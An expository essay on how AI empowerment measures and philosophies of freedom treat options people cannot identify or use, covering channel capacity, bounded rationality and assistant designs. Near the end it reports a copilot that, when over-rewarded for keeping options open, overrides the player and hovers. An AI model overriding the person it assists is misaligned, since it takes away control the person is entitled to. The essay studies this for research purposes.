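# Nominal and effective options: when choices people cannot understand or use count as human empowerment

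## What is an option, and when is it only nominal?

In AI research, empowerment is a measure of how much influence a person or machine could have over what happens next. Some researchers propose that AI systems should aim to increase the empowerment of the people around them, usually by giving those people more options. This proposal raises an older question of whether an option counts if the person who has it cannot understand it, foresee its result or pick it out from the rest.

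Suppose a person faces a panel of 1,024 buttons. Each button produces a different outcome, she may press only one, and she cannot undo the press. In one version of the panel, every button has a label she understands. One plays a song, another sends €50 to her sister, and another waters the garden. If she wants to water the garden, she can find that button and press it. A second version has the same wiring but no labels. She can still reach the garden button as easily, but she cannot tell which one it is. Whatever outcome she wants, her chance of getting it is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%.

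A *nominal option* is an outcome that some available action would bring about, whether or not the person can identify that action. An *effective option* is an outcome she can bring about fairly reliably when she wants it, given what she knows and how she decides. Each panel has 1,024 nominal options. Nearly all of them are also effective if the buttons are labelled and she has enough time to read the labels, but none are effective if the buttons are blank. Whether the blank buttons still add to her freedom is a separate and disputed question.

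"Fairly reliably" has no exact threshold. A 95% chance of getting what she wants surely qualifies and a 0.1% chance surely does not, but reasonable people could draw the line at different places in between. The result also depends on allowing her only one press. If she could press, watch and undo, she would find the garden button after about 512 tries on average, and could label the buttons as she went. So an option can be nominal today and effective next month, provided mistakes do little harm and she has the time.

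### How an option fails to be effective

A person may not understand what she is being offered. Suppose a surgeon offers a patient with severe heartburn a choice between more medication and a "laparoscopic fundoplication". The patient does not know that this means wrapping the top of her stomach around her gullet. She can say yes or no to the phrase, but she does not know enough about the operation to want it or reject it.

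A person may understand an option and still not foresee what it leads to. Suppose a button is labelled "divert the river into the eastern channel". A villager who knows both the river and the channel can picture the water moving from one to the other, but she does not know that diverting it will dry up the western wells within ten years. She could keep the wells full by leaving the button alone, but she cannot learn this from the panel.

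Or she may know all of this and still be unable to select the right button reliably. If the panel has 1,024 clear labels in random order and she has thirty seconds, she can read 60 of them at half a second each, which gives her roughly a 6% chance of finding the one she wants. A tremor, or a habit of choosing whatever is at the top of the list, can make her selection similarly unreliable.

Fixing one of these failures does not always fix the others. For example, a patient may understand the surgeon's phrase once it is put into plain language and still not know how she will feel five years after the operation.

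### Bounded rationality

Economists long used a model of a person who has none of these failures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes this "economic man" as having complete information about his options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the means to work out which is best. A person who lacks any one of the three has the matching failure.

Herbert Simon, the American social scientist who did most to change this picture, proposed a model of choice for organisms of limited computational ability in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1953). He observed that theories of rational choice commonly treat the set of alternatives as one of the "givens", fixed before any calculation starts. That assumption fails for the person facing the blank panel, who has no list of alternatives. In the 1955 version of the paper, Simon called for a kind of rationality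 compatible with the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have in the environments where they live. In 1957 he named this idea *bounded rationality*, meaning decision making limited by information, attention, time and computing ability.

A person can have all the information she needs and still be unable to compute the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which someone has to risk money on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from the definition of π, so standard theory requires her to know it, but working it out could cost more than the prize. Winning the bet is a nominal option for anyone who can name a digit, but a person without a computer can only guess, with a one-in-ten chance of being right.

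To put human error into a formula, researchers need a model of how people miss. One common model is the *Boltzmann-rational chooser*, which takes its name from a distribution in statistical physics. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, use it to work out how an AI system should treat people who make mistakes. The chooser picks each action *a* with a probability that rises with its value *v(a)*:

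P(a) = exp(β · v(a)) / Σ exp(β · v(b)), where the sum runs over every available action b.

The number β is the *rationality parameter*. Suppose a person values tea at 1 and coffee at 0. Her probability of choosing tea is then exp(β) / (exp(β) + 1), which is 50% at β = 0, 73% at β = 1, 95% at β = 3 and above 99% at β = 5. If she instead values coffee at 0.9, she picks tea only 57% of the time at β = 3. People in this model therefore make most of their errors when they lose little value by choosing wrongly, which is one reason to find the model plausible.

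The model is also crude, because it uses a single number to represent ignorance, haste and clumsiness. With β at zero, it describes the person at the blank panel quite well, since she presses at random. It describes the villager badly because, whenever β is above zero, it makes the best option the most likely choice, while someone who is confidently wrong about the river will press the harmful button nearly every time. A modeller could fix this by using the villager's mistaken values in the formula, but would first have to know what they are.

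### Empowerment as channel capacity

The standard definition of empowerment is based on what the surroundings allow and leaves out the chooser. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 in *Empowerment*, where they looked for one quantity behind a bacterium's need for sugar, a chimpanzee's for rank and a person's for money. They argued that sugar, rank and money all bring more options and more potential for control. Counting actions would not capture this, because several actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions. So they used Claude Shannon's theory of communication, treating the action as the signal that goes in, the later state as the signal that comes out, and the world as the channel between them.

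Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the most information that actions could carry about what follows. For a person in state *s*, with *A* for her action and *S′* for the state that results,

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s).

Here *p(a)* is a way of choosing actions, a probability for each one, and *I* is *mutual information*. In words, mutual information is how much an observer who sees only the outcome learns, on average, about which action came before it. Equivalently, it is the drop in uncertainty about the outcome when someone reveals the action:

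I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A).

*H* is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. Its unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.

On the button panel, each button has exactly one outcome, so once the observer knows the button, no uncertainty remains and H(S′ | A) is zero. Empowerment is therefore the largest possible value of H(S′), which is reached when all 1,024 outcomes are equally likely. That value is log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. An observer who sees the garden sprinklers start knows which button she pressed, and would otherwise have needed ten well-chosen yes-or-no questions to find out. In their survey *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) derive the general rule that if every action has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states a person can reach. If the panel were rewired so that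 each button could give any of the 1,024 outcomes with equal probability, both entropies would be 10 bits, and her empowerment, which is their difference, would be zero.

Because the formula takes a maximum over ways of choosing actions, adding actions that duplicate the effects of others does not change the result. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives an example with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. Someone choosing among all 100 at random would almost always reach the same state, and the mutual information would be about 0.08 bits. Choosing the last action half the time raises it to 1 bit, the correct value for two outcomes. The same applies to movement on a grid. With five possible moves (four directions, or staying put), there are 25 two-step sequences, but in open space they end on only 13 different squares, which gives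 3.7 bits.

Measuring empowerment also requires deciding when two outcomes are different. For Klyubin and colleagues, turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right if the agent perceives a difference. A neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives any effect, that control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes empowerment as the options "available and visible" to an organism. But an option only has to be visible after the act, so the person at the blank panel meets this requirement if she sees what her button did once she has pressed it.

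The formula also doesn't predict what anyone will do. Salge and colleagues point out that the maximum assumes a controller who is free to act, whatever her actual habits. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) treats the ideal chooser in the formula as a way to score a situation, not as a model of the human in it. Readers can easily miss this because writers on the subject often use the word "reliably". *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), for example, explains empowerment as the number of distinct states an agent can reliably steer the world into. Here "reliably" describes the wiring, meaning that the same button always does the same thing. An effective option also needs a person who can reliably choose the right button, and the formula leaves out the labels that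 would help her do so.

### Why make human empowerment an AI system's objective?

The formula contains no goals, which is much of its appeal to designers of AI assistants. They usually build an assistant to infer what a person wants from what she does and then help her get it. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) lists ways this can go wrong. The person's true goal may not be among those the assistant considers, or she may make mistakes that its model of her does not allow for. The paper proposes raising her empowerment instead, and illustrates this with a robot that controls four doors. If the person wants door C, a robot that guesses her goal wrongly opens B, while one that raises her empowerment opens both. Opening A or D would not add to her empowerment, because A is too small for her and D leads to the same place as C.

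A simulation on a grid compared an assistant that guessed a person's goal with one that raised her empowerment. The person headed for a goal square unknown to the assistant, which could push heavy blocks out of her way. When she started in the centre with a block on each side, the goal-guessing assistant got her there in all 100 trials if it had a list of two candidate goals that included the right one. Its success rate fell to 55% when the true goal was missing from the list, and to 50% when it treated every square as a possible goal. In the failed trials it pushed a block onto the goal, and the person then stood beside the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new information. The assistant that raised her empowerment succeeded every time but took 4.8 steps on average, against 2.57 for the one with the short, correct list, so an assistant with a reliable shortlist of what someone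 wants does better to use it.

The simulated person in that experiment could walk to any square the blocks did not cut off. Her nominal and effective options were practically the same, so the result provides little evidence about options people cannot use. A further study by Du and colleagues is more relevant because real people took part. They had to land a simulated spacecraft, which is hard mainly because it demands fast reactions. An assistant trained on a rough substitute for empowerment learned to steady the craft, and the players succeeded more often. The assistant helped with options that the players already understood but could not select in time.

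Heitzig and Potham defend goal-free assistance on more general grounds. They argue that human goals change, that behaviour does not fully reveal them, and that predictions of them remain uncertain. Their AI system would need a model of how people behave given each goal they might have, but would not infer which goal is the real one. They replace channel capacity with their own measure, partly because a system that maximised capacity would offer people as many options as possible. These researchers also care about power for its own sake. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues worry that people could lose control through many small, unremarkable transfers to AI systems, and nobody can track such a loss without some way to measure how much control people still have.

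### Why a superintelligent system could widen the gap

Simon tied bounded rationality to the environments in which organisms live. A *superintelligent environment* is one largely shaped by AI systems that plan and understand far better than the people living in it. Its arrival would quickly change people's surroundings but might leave their ability to reason much as it is.

Nominal options are easy to multiply. Ten independent on-off switches give 1,024 combinations, and each further switch doubles the number, so twenty give about a million (20 bits) and thirty about a billion. Someone who reads one label every half second would get through 1,024 labels in under nine minutes, but a million would take her six days without sleep, and a billion about seventeen years. A capable system could presumably group the labels or explain the few that matter to her, so the gap between the options she has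 and those she can understand need not grow this fast. But an objective that rewards new outcomes and not labels gives the system no particular incentive to do this.

Foreseeing what an option leads to may be a tighter limit than reading its label. In a world full of AI systems, a button's effect depends on how those systems respond, so a person who cannot follow their plans cannot foresee the result, however clear the label. Some options may also be impossible to explain. Heitzig and Potham imagine a robot that does research and shares its findings, some of which only the robot can comprehend. They raise the case as a way for the robot to gain more power than the person it serves, and they call it debatable whether that is a problem if her power grows too. The case also bears on what she has gained, because she has the same written instructions as the robot but only the robot can act on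 them.

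## Does an option count toward freedom if the person cannot identify it?

A safe opens only with the ten-digit number 448-961-5237. A person who does not know the number has one attempt to open it. She can dial any ten digits, including the correct ones. Does that mean she can open the safe?

The philosopher Erik Carlson used this safe to answer a puzzle about chess. Howard-Snyder (2009), in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, a paper first printed in 1997, observed that she could make any of many series of moves against Anatoly Karpov, the former world champion, and that at least one of them would beat him. Yet she cannot beat Karpov. Her target was objective consequentialism, the view that people ought to do whatever will in fact have the best results. Her argument has four steps:

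1. On this view, a person ought to produce the best results available to her.
2. Often she cannot, for the same reason that a weak player cannot beat Karpov: she does not know which of her possible acts would do it.
3. Nobody has a duty to do what she cannot do.
4. So objective consequentialism is false.

The argument depends on what "can" means. For Howard-Snyder, a person can do something only if choosing to do it would make it very likely that she does it. Someone who chooses to open a safe without knowing the combination has one chance in ten billion, so she fails this test. Carlson suggested a looser test, on which she can open the safe if some other action would open it and she would succeed in that action if she tried. Dialling 448-961-5237 is such an action, so she passes. The stricter test roughly picks out effective options, and the looser one picks out nominal options.

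The looser test gives people a great many abilities. To use the philosopher Eric Wiland's examples, anyone who can type can strike the keys in the order that spells out an article explaining how to cure AIDS, or the Great American Novel. Yet few people would say that a typist with no medical training is able to write that article. Wiland also used the idea to argue against objective consequentialism. His paper *Monkeys, Typewriters, and Objective Consequentialism* argues that whatever a person does, she could almost certainly have done something else with better results, so if the theory is true, people almost never act rightly.

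Defenders of the theory can reply that it only ranks the actions a person is able to perform. A comment with the same title as Howard-Snyder's paper, *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism* (2009), calls this the chief defence and says she did not take it seriously enough, though it also goes on to argue against the theory. The defence counts "dial 448-961-5237" among the things the person can do, but not "open the safe". It therefore treats them as two abilities, although the same finger movement would exercise both.

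Lucky successes are harder to classify. J. L. Austin, an Oxford philosopher who studied ordinary language, thought that if a golfer sinks a difficult putt, it follows that he could sink it. By the same reasoning, a person who opens the safe with a wild guess could open it. But nobody would then rely on her to open the next one, and how much control a person has depends on that kind of reliability.

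### Having a number that works and knowing which one it is

Logicians have a precise way to separate the two senses of "can". *Agents that Know How to Play* (2004), by Wojciech Jamroga and Wiebe van der Hoek, adds players' knowledge to a formal language for describing what players can bring about by choosing a strategy. A player may have a winning strategy without knowing that she has one. She may know that some strategy wins without knowing which. Or she may know of a particular strategy that it wins.

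A smaller safe makes the difference easy to see. Suppose its combination *c* is one of the 1,000 numbers from 000 to 999, and the person dials a number *a*, once. Write W(c, a) for "dialling *a* opens the safe when the combination is *c*", which is true exactly when *a* equals *c*. Now compare two statements:

- For every c there is an a such that W(c, a).
- There is an a such that, for every c, W(c, a).

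The statements differ only in the order of "every" and "there is". The one that begins with "for every c" is true, because whatever the combination is, some number opens the safe. The other is false, because no single number works for every possible combination. A person who does not know the combination needs a number that works in every case she cannot rule out, but no such number exists.

Information can change this even if the safe stays the same. If she learns that the last digit is 7, 100 combinations remain and her chance of opening it rises from 0.1% to 1%. If she learns the last two digits, it rises to 10%. Once she has the whole number, only one combination remains, and she knows how to open the safe.

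More attempts can also make up for missing information, as they would at the blank panel. If the safe never locks her out, she can dial 000, then 001, and so on. This plan works for any combination and takes at most 2 hours and 47 minutes at ten seconds an attempt. She needs to keep track of which combinations she has tried. If she dialled at random and forgot each attempt, she would have only a 63% chance of success after 1,000 tries.

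The logical test is too strict for some purposes because it requires a plan to work in every case. If the safe locks her out after 999 attempts, she opens it 99.9% of the time, which is reliable by any ordinary standard. But she fails the test because she does not have a strategy that she knows will work. She also fails it if the safe locks her out after three attempts, when she succeeds only 0.3% of the time. A test based on her probability of success would distinguish the two situations.

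The test can also count too many options. Logics of knowledge usually assume that a person knows everything that follows from what she knows. Suppose a beginner faces a chess position in which White can force checkmate in twelve moves. She can see every piece and knows the rules, so the winning strategy follows from what she knows, and the logic counts her as knowing it even though she has little hope of finding it. Like the bettor on a remote digit of π, she lacks the computing power to work out the answer, whereas the person at the safe is missing a fact that no amount of thinking would supply.

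### If nobody stops you, are you free?

Some political philosophers think ignorance does not reduce a person's freedom. They hold a *negative* account of freedom, in which a person loses freedom only when other people prevent her from doing something. Ian Carter developed a way to measure freedom on this basis in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999).

Garnett (2007), in *Ignorance, Incompetence and the Concept of Liberty*, tested Carter's view on a prisoner in a cell whose door has a combination lock. The combination is 7-3-5-1-9-2-8, and the prisoner does not know it. Carter's view seems to lead to a surprising result:

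1. A person is free to do whatever other people do not prevent her from doing.
2. Nobody prevents the prisoner from punching in 7-3-5-1-9-2-8.
3. In this cell, punching in those digits and opening the lock are one action under two descriptions, so the freedom to do one is the freedom to do the other.
4. So the prisoner is free to open the lock.

Carter took the claim about descriptions from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that describing an action in a new way does not create a second action. Garnett objects that if the prisoner is free to open the lock, his captors have failed to imprison him. Carter could avoid this conclusion by denying that the prisoner is free to punch in the digits, but nothing stops the prisoner from punching them in.

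A more moderate version of Carter's view would draw on John Rawls, who distinguished liberty from the worth of liberty in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and said that poverty and ignorance reduce the worth. On this version, the prisoner has a freedom that is worth almost nothing to him. The distinction fits how people talk about legal rights. A person who has never heard of her right to appeal still has it, and a leaflet that explains it makes it useful without giving her a new right. The distinction fits the prisoner less well, because a man who can't get out of a cell appears to lack the freedom itself.

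Huseynli (2023), in *Bivalent Social Freedom*, defends Carter by adding probabilities. If the prisoner has one attempt at a seven-digit code, his chance of success is one in ten million. Huseynli therefore describes him as free to leave with a probability of 0.0000001. This means he is almost certainly unfree to leave, so the result no longer sounds absurd.

But the low probability is hard to reconcile with the claim that the prisoner has a single freedom under two descriptions. He will succeed if he tries to enter 7-3-5-1-9-2-8 but will almost certainly fail if he tries to open the lock, and one freedom cannot have both probabilities. Huseynli could reply that the probability measures how likely the prisoner is to enter those digits by chance. It would then be just as low for any other seven digits, even though the prisoner could enter any of them on request. The low probability makes sense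 only as the chance that the prisoner opens the lock when he tries to, which depends on what he knows.

Matthew Kramer, who also belongs to the negative tradition, ties freedom more closely to ability. His basic claim in *The Quality of Freedom* (2003), which Kramer (2010) repeats, is that a person is free to do something if and only if he is able to do it. According to the passage quoted in Times Higher Education's *You have every right to get angry* (2004), a person is *unfree* to do something only if he would otherwise be able to do it and other people's actions, or their readiness to act, prevent him. This leaves some things a person is neither free nor unfree to do, such as running 100 metres in under ten seconds when he merely lacks the ability.

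Kramer's treatment of long odds then determines whether a person who does not know the combination is able to open the safe. Huseynli quotes him as saying that it is almost always reasonable to treat an overwhelming improbability as an impossibility. On that basis, a prisoner with one chance in ten million is not free to leave, though a person with one chance in ten might be. So Kramer's view of this case may be closer to Garnett's than to Carter's, even though Kramer and Carter both describe freedom as negative.

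### Garnett's argument from counting

Besides giving the example of the prisoner, Garnett argues that nobody can measure freedom without counting ignorance and clumsiness as limits on it.

He begins with two ways of talking about liberty. Suppose a person can get to the park by the number 12 bus or the number 88. She is at liberty to go to the park if either bus will take her. Liberty *of movement* is different, because it requires many possible movements, and someone in a straitjacket who can only move a finger does not have it. In the same way, people who may assemble for five minutes a year on a mountain peak do not have freedom of assembly. From here the argument goes as follows:

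1. Freedom of movement, speech and assembly come in amounts, and a person needs enough of each.
2. To say how much she has, we must count the specific things she is at liberty to do.
3. If ignorance and clumsiness do not limit liberty, everyone has infinitely many such liberties and the count is meaningless.
4. If they do limit it, the count is finite.
5. So anyone who wants to protect these freedoms must accept that ignorance and clumsiness limit liberty.

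Garnett uses a simple definition, on which a person is at liberty to do something if and only if she would do it were she to try. He applies it to arm movements. In theory, an arm can follow infinitely many slightly different paths, but nobody has enough control to follow an exact path on purpose. So the liberties that count are the most precise movements a person can deliberately make.

Any act can be described in endless ways, which raises a similar problem. A footballer who scores a penalty may also win the match and relieve the fans. Garnett imagines that the goal is also the only thing the player did at the exact moment an asteroid hit Alpha Centauri. The player could not do that last thing by trying, because he knows nothing about the asteroid, so it is not one of his liberties.

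The problem arises again with an act's consequences, because they may continue for centuries. Carter counts only the effects that someone could foresee. Garnett agrees with this result but thinks Carter's view does not justify it, because if ignorance does not limit freedom in general, it is unclear why it should do so here.

The claim that the count would otherwise be infinite is the weakest part of this argument. Schmidt (2013) notes in *Freedom and its Distribution* that sets with infinitely many members can sometimes be ranked. Carter also keeps the numbers finite, by dividing space and time into equal units small enough to capture the movements we want to compare. Garnett objects that the only justification for this is that it makes the arithmetic work, but his own method has a related problem. He says that a person can be in Hyde Park at a precise thousandth of a second only by being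 there for about three seconds, so he counts the three-second plan. Huseynli replies that Usain Bolt might need only two seconds. To compare two people, we would have to choose a unit that suits both, which is close to what Carter does.

Huseynli also objects that, on Garnett's definition, people can do things they are not at liberty to do. Someone who speaks no Italian might, by coincidence, produce the sounds of a correct Italian sentence. She would then have said something that, on Garnett's definition, she was not at liberty to say. The case is similar to Austin's golfer. Garnett can accept this result if liberty is about what people can do by trying, since the speaker was not trying to say that sentence and could not have said it on purpose. The objection is stronger for anyone who thinks freedom is about which events are possible.

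Even if we accept Garnett's account in full, the blank panel of 1,024 buttons still gives a person 1,024 liberties, because she can press any particular button whenever she tries. But she lacks the liberty to water the garden or to send money to her sister. Labels would add a liberty for each of the 1,024 outcomes. So someone who added up liberties in Garnett's way would still have a reason to install blank buttons, although a weaker one. Garnett leaves open how much each liberty should weigh, and most people would presumably give very little weight to pressing a button with no idea what it does.

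### Real opportunities and an adequate range

Many philosophers and economists call a freedom *formal* when no rule or person stands in the way, and *effective* when the person can use it. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen built his capability approach on this difference. A person's *capability* is the range of things she can do or be, such as moving about, being well fed or taking part in politics. Two people with the same goods can have very different capabilities. A bicycle gives mobility to someone who can ride and has a passable road, but little to someone who cannot use her legs or who lives where custom forbids women to cycle. Sen emphasizes such personal, social and environmental factors because they determine how much opportunity a resource gives a person.

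In Sen's approach, people's opportunities depend partly on how well they can use their resources, and knowledge fits naturally among the factors that affect this. If a clinic gives two patients the same leaflet listing twenty treatments, and only one of them can read, they have the same resource but different opportunities. Sen does not require people to make every choice alone, and he allows that a person can be freer when others reliably carry out her wishes.

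Schmidt defends a similar view. He counts a person as free to do something when she is able to attempt it and would have a high enough chance of success if she did. He takes into account both her cognitive abilities and outside resources such as money. He added the condition about attempting because of cases such as a machine in someone's brain that stops her from ever forming the intention. The condition also seems to cover a patient who has never heard of a treatment, since she cannot set out to get it even if her doctor would provide it at once.

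Schmidt compares twin brothers who are alike in most respects except that one is blind. If freedom only requires that nobody interferes, the brothers are equally free, which he finds hard to believe. He also argues that people value freedom because their preferences change, so options in reserve are useful, and because they learn how to live partly by trying different ways of living. Options that a person could never take serve neither purpose. Schmidt adds, following the philosopher Tom Hurka, that an autonomous person has to reject some options, and she can only meaningfully reject what she could have chosen. Much the same seems true of options she cannot identify. A person who presses one blank button has not rejected the other 1,023 outcomes.

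These are good arguments that usable options are what we want from freedom, but they do not show that it is unimportant whether other people prevent us from acting. Huseynli thinks a road blocked by strikers differs morally from one blocked by a landslide, even if the driver is equally stuck. Schmidt can agree, because like Kramer he equates freedom with ability but says that a person is unfree only when her inability is suitably connected to what other people could do.

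Joseph Raz, a legal and political philosopher, asked instead in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) which options a person needs to run her own life. He imagined a man trapped in a pit who has enough food and plenty of choices, but only trivial ones, such as whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his left ear. Raz also imagined a woman alone on an island with a fierce animal that hunts her. Everything she does may decide whether she survives, so she never gets to make any other kind of choice. Neither has an *adequate range of options*, which for Raz means options that differ from each other and include both small matters and large, lasting ones.

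Raz's requirement also concerns the person, since he thinks an autonomous life needs enough mental ability to form and carry out plans, along with an adequate range of options and independence from coercion and manipulation. A panel with 1,024 labelled buttons that all play songs would not offer an adequate range. A panel of blank buttons offers a good range of outcomes, but a person cannot use it to plan. Once the range is adequate, there is no general reason in Raz's account to keep adding to it, whereas some measures rise with every new outcome.

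### Rankings that count options

Economists who study freedom of choice have a simple version of such a measure. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu published it in 1990 in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*. They asked how to rank sets of options by the freedom they offer, and proposed three conditions, or axioms:

- **No choice:** any two sets with one option each offer the same freedom.
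- **More is better:** a set with two different options offers more freedom than a set with only one of them.
- **Independence:** adding the same new option to two sets does not change which of them offers more freedom.

Together, these conditions leave only one possible ranking, in which a set offers more freedom exactly when it has more options. Suppose the options are tea, coffee, milk and juice. Tea alone ties with milk alone, because neither offers a choice. Adding coffee to both preserves the tie, so {tea, coffee} ties with {milk, coffee}. Coffee alone also ties with juice alone, so adding milk to both shows that {milk, coffee} ties with {milk, juice}. Therefore {tea, coffee} ties with {milk, juice}. Any two pairs tie by the same reasoning, which extends to larger sets.

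Pattanaik and Xu presented this result more as a puzzle than as a recommendation, because ranking freedom by the number of options seems crude. A choice between a train and a car surely offers more freedom than a choice between a red car and a blue one, but the ranking treats them as equal. Sen objected that it also ignores how good the options are, so that three dreadful options count as much as three excellent ones. Other economists have tried to fix the ranking by taking into account the options' diversity or value.

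Such repairs don't help with the blank panel. It has the same outcomes as the labelled panel, so they are equally diverse and equally good. Any ranking based only on the set of outcomes must therefore rank the two panels as equal. A ranking can distinguish them only if it includes information about the person, such as what she knows or how likely she is to get what she wants.

Even the modest axiom that two options are better than one assumes that people can tell their options apart. Suppose a person has one button, which plays a song, and someone adds a button that waters the garden. If both are labeled, she can get either result when she wants it. If both are blank, she has to guess, and she gets the song only half the time she wants it, whereas before she always got it. This one example is enough to show that the axiom needs the assumption, though it doesn't show how common such losses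 are.

### Which disagreements are about words?

Everyone in this dispute can agree that nobody stops the person from dialling, that one number would open the safe, and that she has one chance in ten billion of finding it. If two philosophers accept these facts and still argue about whether she is "free to open the safe", their disagreement is largely verbal. They could end it by using one word for what nobody prevents her from doing and another for what she can do by trying. Garnett thinks appeals to ordinary usage are inconclusive, since people use "liberty" in too many ways. Where to draw the line for "fairly reliably" is also mostly a verbal matter, because the probability is more informative than the label.

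Probabilities can resolve another part of the dispute. Suppose we weight each outcome on the panel by the person's chance of getting it when she wants it. The labelled panel scores 1,024 if she has time to read the labels. The blank panel scores 1,024 times 1/1,024, which is 1, the same as a panel with a single labelled button. A follower of Carter who uses probabilities this way would give much the same advice as a follower of Garnett, though the two would describe it differently.

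Whichever definition we adopt, it remains an open moral question what people owe to someone who is ignorant through nobody's fault. Suppose one panel never had labels, and someone peeled the labels off another to keep a person from using it. Her chance of watering the garden is the same at both. Most defenders of negative freedom would say that only the peeled panel makes her unfree, since they count ignorance as a constraint when other people are responsible for it. They would blame whoever peeled off the labels. Garnett wants the concept of liberty to cover both cases, and concludes that promoting liberty requires spreading knowledge and developing people's abilities.

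Measured freedom also depends on whose knowledge the measure uses. According to Huseynli, Carter counts the consequences that the best-informed person could foresee. The villager in the earlier example does not know that diverting the river will dry up her wells. If a hydrologist could predict it, saving or losing the wells still counts among the things she is free to bring about. In a superintelligent environment, the best-informed observer might be an AI system, if we allow it to take that role. The villager's measured freedom would then grow whenever the system learned to predict another consequence of her actions, even if it told her nothing.

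## Do information-based measures of empowerment notice options nobody can use?

Channel capacity, the standard measure of empowerment, does not depend on whether anyone knows what the available actions do. In Shannon's theory, the sender and receiver have already agreed on a suitable code, which for a person would be a list of which action produces which outcome. A person at the blank panel of 1,024 buttons has no such list, but she still scores 10 bits because the formula measures what someone with the list could do in her place.

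In this case she can reach the maximum even without the list, because she only has to give every button an equal chance, which she can do without looking.

The original version counts an effect only if the person can sense it, as with the patient and the neuron. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) sets the same condition. Suppose a person controls a power grid with 1,024 settings but can only ever observe whether her lights are on. Her empowerment is then at most 1 bit, however much the settings differ in other ways. So this version discounts some options that nobody can use, those whose results the person would never notice.

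Much of the later work on AI assistants drops this requirement. It measures the person's influence on the state of the world, whether or not she perceives that state, so the grid scores the full 10 bits. This makes no difference in a small simulation where everyone sees everything, but it could matter a lot in a superintelligent environment, where many outcomes might look alike to the people living with them.

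Du and colleagues use a version of the formula that fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance, without feedback. The score therefore leaves out trial and error, the most obvious way for a person to turn nominal options into effective ones.

### Fewer actions, or random ones

In *Impoverished Empowerment*, Anthony, Polani and Nehaniv questioned the assumption that a creature can explore everything its surroundings allow. They limited the bandwidth of its action sequences, which is roughly the number of different sequences available to it. This left mainly the most important sequences and let them extend the calculation much further into the future.

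A limit on memory might help by reducing how many sequences of moves a creature has to compare. A creature with five possible moves has about 9.8 million ten-step sequences. Suppose it can store only eight sequences, which is 3 bits' worth. It could extend each of the eight by one move, keep the best eight of the 40 results, and repeat, so it would never have to compare more than 40 sequences at once.

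This brings the measure closer to Simon's chooser with limited computing ability. But a person may not understand even a small repertoire. With a 3-bit limit, she scores 3 bits at either panel, because she can choose among eight buttons without knowing what any of them does.

Du and colleagues changed the measure for a more practical reason. Their assistant had to learn while a person was playing, and calculating channel capacity takes too long for that. For the spacecraft experiment, they simulated ten random action sequences from each position and measured the variance of where the craft ended up, with higher variance giving a higher score.

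Variance can rank outcomes differently from information. Two equally likely outcomes 100 metres apart have a variance of 2,500 square metres but amount to 1 bit, while 1,024 equally likely outcomes spaced evenly along a single metre have a variance of less than 0.1 square metres but amount to 10 bits. Gusts of wind would also increase the variance without giving the pilot any more control, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that their substitute assumes the noise is the same everywhere. Because the simulated actions are random, the calculation describes a pilot who has no idea what the controls do, yet she scores high as long as the results vary.

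The resulting assistant was still useful. Twenty people aged 21 to 49 practised the game for 25 rounds, then played 50 rounds with each of two automatic copilots, in an order that varied between players. Both copilots earned a reward when the craft landed at the right site, although neither could see where that was. One also earned a small bonus for a wide spread of outcomes. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with that copilot and 17% with the other.

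It is less clear whether the bonus made players feel more in control. On a seven-point scale, they rated the copilot with the bonus 4.7 for leaving them enough control and the one without it 3.6, but this difference was not statistically significant once the researchers corrected for the number of questions. Players did rate the copilot with the bonus significantly higher for making parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55). Their comments suggest that it steadied the craft but took away some of their control over the side thrusters.

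Du and colleagues also found that when they made the bonus too large, the copilot tended to override the player and hover. A hovering craft keeps many landing sites within reach, but the player can't land at any of them if the copilot keeps hovering.

### Measuring what people actually do

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, proposed a measure that depends on the person's behaviour. They call it *effective empowerment*. The name is a technical term and does not mean that her options are effective in the sense used here. The measure drops the maximum from the formula for channel capacity and uses the probabilities with which she really acts:

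E is the expected value of Σ γᵗ · I(aₜ ; s⁺ | sₜ), where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on.

Here *aₜ* is the person's action at step *t*, *sₜ* is the state at that step, and *s⁺* is a state some random number of steps later. Her behaviour and the assistant's both affect what happens in between. The number γ, between 0 and 1, gives later terms in the sum less weight and also determines how far ahead *s⁺* tends to be. The average is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, or about ten steps when γ = 0.9.

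Myers and colleagues dropped the maximum because an assistant can observe what people do but has no data on what a more capable person would do in their place. They also argue that the new measure favours the states a person is trying to reach over all the states she could reach.

The assistant can't calculate the formula directly, because in a complicated world there are too many possible futures. Instead, it learns by comparison, a method called *contrastive learning*:

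1. The person and the assistant act together, and the computer records what happens.
2. A neural network learns to match each recorded moment, including the person's action, with a state that really came later, and to tell that state apart from states that followed other moments.
3. Another network learns the same task without access to the person's action.
4. Subtracting the second network's score from the first gives, up to a constant, the logarithm of P(later state | present state and her action) / P(later state | present state).
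5. The assistant receives this difference as a reward and learns by trial and error to earn more of it.

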